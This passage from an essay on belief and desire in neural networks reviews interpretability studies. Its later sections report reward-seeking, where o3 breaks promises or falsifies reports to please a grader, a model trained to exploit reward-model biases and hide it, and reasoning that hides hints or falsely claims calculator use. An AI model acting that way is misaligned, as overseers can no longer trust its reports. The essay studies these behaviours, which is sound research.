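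They then switched off the units that responded to one such pattern and measured the probability the network gave the move. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. So the units do much of what their rules suggest, but something else in the network must also contribute, because the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in most positions.

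The rule for legal moves fits in one sentence, but it covers 960 patterns on the board, counting every starting square, direction and number of trapped discs. The network seems to have learned many of these patterns separately. "It believes that a move must trap a disc" is a good summary of how the network plays, like the remark about the chess program and its queen, but researchers haven't found a single state that represents the general rule.

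The claim "It takes E6 to be black" is much better supported. One record of E6 feeds many units that detect different patterns, and when researchers change the record, the predicted moves change to match. The record is clearly a stable state that many parts of the network use.

Even so, Ramsey and colleagues would not call the record of E6 a belief. They point out that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, while a pattern of activations is gone as soon as the network processes something else. In Chalmers's terms, the record would be a passing *judgment*, and a lasting belief would be in the weights.

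### How far does the record reach?

Othello-GPT has only one task, so these experiments can't show whether its record of the board would help with another task. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this with similar networks and are sceptical. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always chose a turn that was possible, and probes could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

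A driver who knows the city has the same options at a corner however the taxi got there. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks accepted the same onward routes after two different routes to the same intersection, and often they did not. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the routes the networks produced, it contained streets that could not exist. The networks also became much worse at navigating when forced to take detours.

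In their 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues briefly trained Othello networks further on new tasks that depended on the board, then examined which boards the networks treated alike. The networks tended to lump together different boards that allowed the same next moves. That would be an odd mistake for someone consulting a picture of the board, but it makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move.

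The experiments on E6 show that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board for the task it learned. A probe can read the position of every disc from the network, but the network may not be able to use that information for anything else. This limits what one can predict by calling the record a belief, because we expect a person who knows where the discs are to be able to count them, describe them or play a different game with them.

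### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Language models answer questions on many subjects, so they are a better place to look for lasting beliefs that serve many purposes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Kevin Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes how they changed single facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) looked for where a language model stores a fact. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its activations for the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations at one point at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought "Seattle" back. Based on this result, they changed the weights in one middle layer so that the activations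 for "Eiffel Tower" would lead to "Rome" instead of "Paris".

In tests on thousands of such edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for about 96% of reworded prompts. It mostly kept its answers about similar subjects, favouring the right answer in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before the edits. The edits also affected longer texts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would write about it as a sight there.

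An edit can work without revealing how the model stored the fact, so this may not be the separate storage that Ramsey and colleagues challenged their critics to find, even though it looks like it. The edit could override information that is stored elsewhere in the model. Peter Hase and colleagues gave a reason to suspect something similar in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that the layers where Meng's method located a fact were a poor guide to which layers were best to edit, and that editing other layers often changed the fact just as well.

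The edits also left many related answers unchanged. Meng and colleagues noted that the edits work in one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when it is asked for a famous landmark in Seattle. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested longer chains of facts in *MQuAKE*, also from 2023. If an edit gives the United Kingdom a new prime minister, the model should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the British prime minister. Edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but failed badly on questions like this.

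People don't draw every conclusion from what they believe either. Ramsey and colleagues allow that someone may believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom, so an occasional lapse is compatible with belief. But if editing a network changes only how it completes sentences that closely resemble the edited one, it is more accurate to say that the network has learned a new way to finish that sentence than that it now believes the tower is in Rome.

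### How deeply can a model hold a false fact?

Stewart Slocum and colleagues measured this difference in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They implanted false facts in language models and judged the depth of each belief by three standards. The model had to apply the fact in situations several steps removed from it, such as rough numerical estimates. It had to stick to the fact when challenged or told to examine its own answer critically. And a probe had to show that the model's activations represented the fact much as they represented facts it had already learned.

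By these standards, neither editing selected weights nor stating the false fact in the prompt implanted it deeply. The researchers often succeeded by having a language model write many documents that took the fact for granted, such as news reports or textbook passages, and training the target model on them. Many of the facts then behaved much like genuine knowledge. But facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were easier to overturn, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

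Facts implanted by training are some of the best examples of lasting states that work as beliefs. One implanted fact changes answers to many kinds of question, including some that require further reasoning, and it persists when challenged. It also has to fit with what the model has already learned, and this requirement is hard to explain if the training merely added fixed replies.

It is unclear how unified these states are. A model trained on a large collection of documents can learn many consequences of a fact one by one, as well as the fact itself. Testing consequences several steps removed from the fact makes it less likely that the model learned each answer separately, but can't rule this out for every answer. Training may also change weights throughout the model, and nobody has shown that an implanted fact is stored in a separate place. In that respect the models resemble Network B,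 which learned an additional statement without gaining a new part to store it. If the models do have the implanted beliefs, they have them in the way Clark and Egan thought possible, as beliefs that are distinct in the model's behavior but scattered across its weights.

### Does a network mark what it takes to be true?

A model has to represent "Paris is in Spain" even to reject it. So if it has beliefs, something should distinguish the statements it accepts from those it represents without accepting. Several groups have looked for a direction in the activations that does this.

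In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported good evidence for a state that works as a belief. They gave Llama 2 models simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. In the larger models, the activations for true and false statements lay in clearly different regions, and a linear probe trained on one subject often worked on others. To test whether the model used this difference, they shifted the activations for false statements along the direction that separated true from false. The model then tended to treat those statements as true, and a shift the other way made it treat true statements as false.

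But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already shown, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (also from 2023), that probes of this kind trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". They later cited the resulting low scores in their standards for belief. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true but doesn't reliably classify "Paris is not in France" as false is detecting something other than truth.

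Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions in the activations of several models. Along the first, true statements score high and false ones low, whatever the wording. The second gives the same scores for plain statements but reverses them for statements with "not". If the scores were 1 and −1, a true statement with "not" would score 1 along the first direction and −1 along the second, and a false one would score −1 and 1.

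| Statement | Truth direction | Direction that flips with "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on plain statements doesn't force it to separate the two directions, so it may learn their sum. It will then classify plain statements perfectly but do no better than chance on the other kind. Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds, which let them isolate the truth direction, and their classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

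So the early failure came partly from flaws in how researchers trained the probes, and it may also have come from testing weaker models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that some language models have no consistent truth direction, while more capable ones tend to have a clearer one, especially when statements contain "not". In those models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on more complicated logical combinations and on answers to questions.

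There is now fairly strong evidence that capable models carry information about truth, but weaker evidence that they use it, because changing whether a model labels a sentence "true" is very different from changing what it advises, plans or infers. A direction in the model's activations that affected only its answers to "Is this true?" would be another local habit, though a very general one. The work on implanted facts helps because it tests the same facts with probes and with many kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the direction the probes read produces that behaviour.

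### From representing to believing

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think the evidence is already good enough to conclude that large language models have robust inner representations (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). They draw five conditions for representation from philosophers' theories. An inner state must carry information about the world, help cause what the system does, and take part in reasoning of a familiar kind. Its structure must also mirror that of what it represents, as when a model's states for colours are related to each other in ways that resemble the relations between the colours. Finally, it must result from a selection process, which for a network is training.

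Their main case study for the first condition is Othello-GPT, which is also good evidence for the second. It is weaker evidence for the third, because much of its play consists of separate patterns. Results from a network with 25 million weights, trained only on Othello, also can't establish what ChatGPT contains. The results on implanted facts are closer to the evidence required, because they concern general language models and include reasoning.

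Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain how language models behave. They are right that memorisation alone can't explain Othello-GPT. But Vafa's results support the weaker objection that a network can have a real internal record of its world and still use it only for the task it learned. Whether a state works as a belief may therefore vary from state to state, even within the same model.

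A representation is also only part of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that nearly every theory of belief connects beliefs to dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that networks have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. Othello-GPT, for example, accurately represents whose discs are where but isn't disposed to use that information to win. It predicts losing moves as readily as winning ones because it was trained on random games.

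## Do networks contain states that work as desires?

A network like Othello-GPT can have an accurate record of the world without having any preference about what happens in it. To explain an action by a desire, we need a state that makes the system favour one outcome over another. Researchers know much less about such states than about beliefs, and Chalmers notes that work on reading attitudes from networks has largely neglected attitudes other than belief and knowledge. One reason is that researchers lack independent labels for training a probe to find a goal.

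A network may also pursue a goal without a separate state that works as a desire. An electric kettle heats water until the steam bends a metal strip, which cuts the power. It behaves as if it wanted to boil water, but no part of it represents 100 degrees the way a thermostat's dial represents a target temperature, so it has no setting that someone could change to make it stop at 80. Similarly, if a network pursues the same goal in every run, that goal may be built into its weights without any activation representing it.

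"The network wants X" can therefore mean three things: that training rewarded X, that the network behaves as if it wanted X, or that it represents X and selects its actions by whether they lead to X. Philosophers disagree about how much of this a desire requires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) cites Robert Stalnaker's view that a desire is a tendency to do whatever would achieve the desired result if one's beliefs were correct. On that view, a system has a desire if it behaves the right way in enough different circumstances. Representationalists think whether it has a desire also depends on what is inside the system. Whichever view is right, behaviour alone can't show that a belief-desire explanation is faithful to how the network computes its outputs.

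### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. The network got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 levels, the network reached the coin reliably.

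When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network still avoided the monsters competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Until then, anyone watching would have said that the network wanted the coin and believed it was at the end of the level, and that explanation would have predicted its behaviour very well.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 new levels. Their network got the coin in 59.13% of them, but this is weak evidence that it aimed for the coin. A program that only moved right or jumped right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The trained network's small advantage may come from being better at staying alive. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their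 own company's remedy, so they had an interest in the ordinary network doing badly. However, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, also reports a network that typically ignored the coin.

The original explanation could have been wrong about the desire or about the belief. The network may have wanted only to go right, or it may have wanted the coin and believed that coins are always beside the end wall, whatever the screen showed. Langosco and colleagues ran a test that helps decide between these, although they designed it for another purpose. They let the character run through the end wall. A player looking for a coin beside the wall should stop there, but all 114 times the network reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "It wants to go right" therefore predicts the network's behavior better than any explanation that mentions the coin, though a tendency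 this simple may be no more than a habit.

The same experiment shows how a researcher could look inside a network and pick out the wrong desire. The training method gives the network two outputs. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. The training program uses this estimate to improve the actor, but the actor doesn't use it when choosing a move, and the two had learned different things. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. Its estimate was highest just before the character passed through the wall. A researcher who took this estimate for the network's desire, as would be natural, would have wrongly predicted that the character would stop there.

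When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the network became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could get coins placed anywhere. Training rewarded all of these networks for getting the coin, so we can't tell from what training rewarded which goal a network will pursue when conditions change.

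In another game, a network earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. An observer could have said that the network wanted keys in order to open chests. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already had, displayed in a corner of the screen.

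### Measuring goal-directed behaviour

Langosco and colleagues also wanted to distinguish a network that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that is merely lost. They adapted a method that compares how probable a path is under two hypotheses. The first is that whatever produced the path was heading for a particular square, with the probability averaged over all the squares it might have been heading for. The second is that it was following a fixed table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left".

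When the researchers moved the goal but the path still led to its old position, the first hypothesis made the path millions of times more probable than the second. For paths that wandered at random, the table of reactions fit slightly better. The method classified both kinds of path correctly, but it tests whether a path looks purposeful, regardless of what produced it. The researchers generated these paths with simple rules of their own, such as "take the shortest route to the old position", without using a trained network.

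In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a more general measure. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice between *n* actions, the score is

max over β of the average of [log π_β(*a*) − log(1/*n*)], where π_β(*a*) is proportional to exp(β*U*(*a*))

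*U*(*a*) is how well action *a* serves the assumed goal, and β is how strictly we assume the system follows that goal. If β is 0, the predictions are no better than random guessing. The larger β is, the more confidently we predict the action that serves the goal best. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the actual choices.

Suppose a character at a fork always goes right. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum score for a choice between two actions is 1.

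| Supposed goal | Coin always on the right | Coin on the left half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 1 | 0 |
| Go right | 1 | 1 |

The measure can't distinguish the two goals if the coin is always on the right, but only "go right" keeps its score when the coin is moved.

This usefully makes "behaves as if it wanted X" precise. But the score depends on which situations the researchers test and which goals they think of. If they allow any goal, including the goal of making exactly the moves the system makes, every predictable system gets the highest score. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem about inferring preferences. The score also doesn't distinguish a program that looks up "right" in a table from one that works out where its goal is and moves toward it.

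### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to find a goal inside a network. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always within the top-right five-by-five squares during training. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

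Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes parted, they could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time. One of these, a straight-line distance through the walls, helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for walking distance, which would not happen if the mouse simply wanted the cheese.

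A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high at the position of the cheese. The researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work for every location, and it worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner.

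They also ran a version of the swap test on 200 mazes. Copying the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse's route mainly by recording where the cheese is, but they also carry other information. Moving the actual cheese steered the mouse better than changing the channels did, so other parts of the network must also use the cheese's position.

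Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. That is true in the sense that the mouse often heads for the cheese, but the channels record the cheese's location. Altering them was like changing the robot's belief about where the parcel was while leaving its order to fetch the parcel the same. The mouse went to the new location because something else in the network still directed it towards cheese.

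In another experiment, they subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they removed this vector while the mouse was moving, the mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese. But in many mazes the effect was the same as hiding the cheese, which suggests that removing the vector stopped the network from detecting the cheese rather than weakening a desire for it. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese.

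A similar vector for the top-right corner did attract the mouse there, and the researchers suggest that it raises the "priority" of the corner, which would be closer to a desire. However, they made the vector by comparing a maze in which a path leads right into the corner with one in which it doesn't, so the vector may only represent that the corner is reachable.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Plans are easier to look for than desires, because a researcher can label them by watching what the agent later does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to look for plans in a network that plays Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. It can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Nobody had given the network a model of the game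 or a method for planning.

For each square of the grid, the researchers trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Both kinds did far better than probes trained on the board alone. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes from both ends, and it sometimes abandoned a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

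To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They altered its activations to mark the squares on the short route "never" and to mark a square at the start of the long route with the direction to take. The agent then solved the level by walking the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. In levels where a box had to go the long way, these changes worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked about 30% of the time for walking and 4% to 32% of the time for boxes.

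A trial counted as a success only if the agent also solved the puzzle. In successful trials, then, the researchers changed the agent's plan, and the agent followed the new plan toward the same goal as before. This is good evidence that the network represents its future actions and acts on that representation, but it doesn't show what gives the network the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets.

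Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to an answer by working out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same design. They didn't need probes, because individual channels already showed the plan. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel meant that the agent would push a box right from there. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as planning channels. When they stopped those channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the planning channels.

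The weights that connect these channels do the planning. Some start a route at each box and each target. Others extend a route by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues understood this well enough to make a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 board, by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

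Taufeeque and colleagues also found a difference between what the training rewarded and what the network evaluates. Training deducted 0.1 points for each move, so it rewarded speed. The network tends to choose short routes, as if it wanted to finish quickly, but the activations that represent a route don't record its length. A short route usually wins because the network builds all routes at the same rate, so the short one connects to its target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. The preference for speed is real, but it comes from how the weights build plans, not from a state that represents speed as a goal.

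Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. Of the game-playing networks here, it is the best candidate for representing a goal and selecting actions by whether they lead to it. It records where the targets are, builds routes to them, drops the routes that don't work and follows one that does. But the aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be in the weights, which always start routes at targets. The researchers don't identify an activation that could be changed to give the network the goal of putting the boxes somewhere else.

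### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In some systems built on language models, the goal is easy to find because someone has written it down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe characters in the simulated town of Smallville, each controlled by a program that stores the character's memories and aims as sentences and repeatedly prompts a language model for the character's next action. One character's description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character invited others in the town and asked what they would like to do at the party. Anyone could give the character a different aim by editing its description.

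But the language model that reads the file may have acquired aims of its own in training. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic *grader* scores the models' answers. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both models behave the same way. This is the same ambiguity as with the coin at the end of the level, but researchers can't resolve it with a change as simple as moving the coin.

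In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents each, a method Slocum and colleagues had used to implant false facts. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of Python code and that users preferred another. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

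If *f* is a style and R is how often a copy uses it, the basic measure is

R(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer *f*)

The result is positive if the model sides with the grader. The two authorities being compared must disagree, because models infer one authority's preferences from another's. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. A model that only wanted to help users could adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users liked it too.

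Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the grader and the users as a test and wrote the code the users were said to prefer.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right aim, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means the method was not fully validated.

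They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less from version to version when the conflict was between two of those three. This counts against the idea that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

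Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but its task turned out to require that tool.

| What the documents said | Prediction if the model serves the grader | Prediction if it serves the leadership | Early o3 broke its promise | Late o3 broke its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Breaks it | Keeps it | 40% | 87% |
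| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Keeps it | Breaks it | 24% | 9% |

A model that valued honesty for its own sake would keep its promise in both cases, and one that cared only about finishing would break it in both. The late version behaved as a model trying to satisfy the grader would. The early version showed the same tendency, but weakly. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave similar results.

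This is a stronger test than watching what a model does, because any single action depends on both a belief and a desire. If a model keeps its promise, it may value honesty, or it may want a high score and believe that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues set the model's belief about what the grader rewards and left the task unchanged, so the two desires lead to different actions. This evidence suggests that a desire to be honest often doesn't explain late o3's honest answers, even though assuming that desire would predict them correctly.

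The test still depends on the documents changing only the intended beliefs. Training on the documents produces a new model, and the researchers didn't compare it broadly with the original on unrelated tasks. The o3 results also come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A weak result is hard to interpret, because a model may learn a fact from the documents but fail to recall it during a task.

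Even if all of this went perfectly, the test would show that behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader without locating a desire inside the model. Many mechanisms could produce this dependence. The weights might contain a general tendency to find out what earns a high score and do it, or many separate habits that each respond to some mention of grading. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish between a model that wants a high score for its own sake and one that wants it as a means, for instance to avoid further changes to its weights. The two could behave very differently once nobody was grading them.

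Some evidence from inside other models comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which Højmark and colleagues cite. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, altering the activations to counteract the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so that model does use the representation. But this result has the same ambiguity as the cheese vector, since the change might make the model care less about the grader or make it unaware that there is one.

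### Planting a goal and looking for it

Researchers can work around the lack of labels by giving a model a goal and testing whether others can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents. This is better evidence of a general aim than trained habits alone would be, because the model combined a new belief about what reward models score highly with an existing tendency to seek high scores.

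Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. These three could examine the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The successful teams' methods included searching the training documents, questioning the model in unusual ways and looking for interpretable features in its activations.

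The result shows that people can discover a hidden objective when they have enough access, and that looking beyond ordinary behaviour helps. It is weaker evidence that they found the desire itself. An investigator can infer the probable objective from a document about reward models' biases, but not where the model stores it. An active feature related to those biases shows that the model is representing them, but it would also have to represent them to avoid exploiting them. To show that a state works as the desire, researchers would have to change it and find that the model still represented what reward models rate highly but no longer tailored its answers to match.

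A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues say they trained their test models so little that the training probably instilled surface patterns more than deep preferences. Marks and colleagues trained their model on many documents about a single theme, which gave the investigators something definite to search for. The CoinRun network's training included no documents about going right, only levels in which going right always led to the coin.

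## Do a language model's stated reasons match its computation?

A language model can write its own belief-desire explanation, whereas a classifier such as the parole network outputs a score and someone else has to supply the beliefs and aims behind it. If a bank asks a language model why it refused a loan, the model may answer that it thought the applicant's debts were too high and wanted to protect the bank. But the model produces this answer the same way it produces any other text, so the answer may describe what happened inside the model when it refused the loan, or it may only be what a person would plausibly write.

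If a language model refuses first and gives its reasons only when asked, those reasons can't have helped produce the refusal. But if it writes out its reasoning first, that text becomes part of the input for every later token, including the word "refuse", so it can help produce the refusal. Peters's contrast between officials, who tend to live up to the reasons they state, and networks, which don't, is therefore less clear for a model that reasons before it answers. Even then, the model may have computed the refusal before it wrote anything, or its answer may depend on something it never writes down.

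### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-studied example of a model giving reasons only after it has answered is a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write down any steps.

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a stand-in, which *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, calls a "replacement model". They trained it to approximate parts of the original using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features each respond to a single recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and kept the strongest connections to produce a diagram of the steps from question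 to answer.

The diagram for 36 + 59 had two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated something like an entry in a memorised addition table, which led to "the sum ends in 5". Together the paths give 95, and neither carries a one.

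When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the 95 again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. Its answer was partly right, because it had looked up 6 + 9, but it left out the estimate. It also fluently described carrying the 1, which it hadn't done, much like the people who explained why they had chosen a jam they had in fact rejected.

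Lindsey and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever weight adjustments made its answers more accurate. Nothing in training requires its explanations to match how it adds.

The diagram describes the stand-in, so the researchers also had to intervene on Claude itself. The table entry for 6 and 9 is active even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so that volume came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the entry is active when Claude is about to write the year. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, whose sum ends in 8, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence for the last-digit path, though it doesn't test the path that estimates the size of the sum.

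Tracing leaves a lot unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Some of the original model's activity falls into error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each point, only what it does with them. According to Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a person needs a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a model's reasoning may run to thousands of words.

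### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the same model when it wrote its reasoning before its answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the diagram showed that the model really did find it by taking the square root of 64. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute unaided. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign that it had calculated the cosine.

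In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying this by 5 gave 4. According to the diagram, it had worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 because it was about to multiply by 5, and had written the result as the cosine. When the researchers turned down the features for "4" and "divide by 5", the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model's written reasoning arrived at the new number. The model gave 8 as the square root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

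A better belief-desire explanation would be that the model believed the user's answer was 4 and wanted to agree. The experiment supports the belief, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to agree, because the method doesn't explain why the model drew on the user's answer.

Since tracing takes so long, most researchers test stated reasoning without examining the model's internals. An early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions. In some tests, the questions followed worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote reasoning that made it look correct. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers influenced by this or another bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

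In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or a line of metadata that contained the answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. For more troubling hints, such as a note offering the answer from a source the model had no permission to use, the figures were 20% and 29%. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

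Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings where following a wrong hint earned reward. It learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) ran the hint test on newer reasoning models from several families and found a higher overall rate of acknowledgement, but it used different models and questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. The rate was 69.7% when a language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and 82.6% when a system based partly on keywords did. For hints about what the user thought, the two methods' rates differed by 43 percentage points. This could happen because a model can write "the user suggests C" and then argue for C on other grounds, which makes it hard to say whether it has acknowledged the hint. In every family, models acknowledged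 hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Models also mentioned hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so a customer who sees only the answer learns less about what influenced it.

### When the model needs the text

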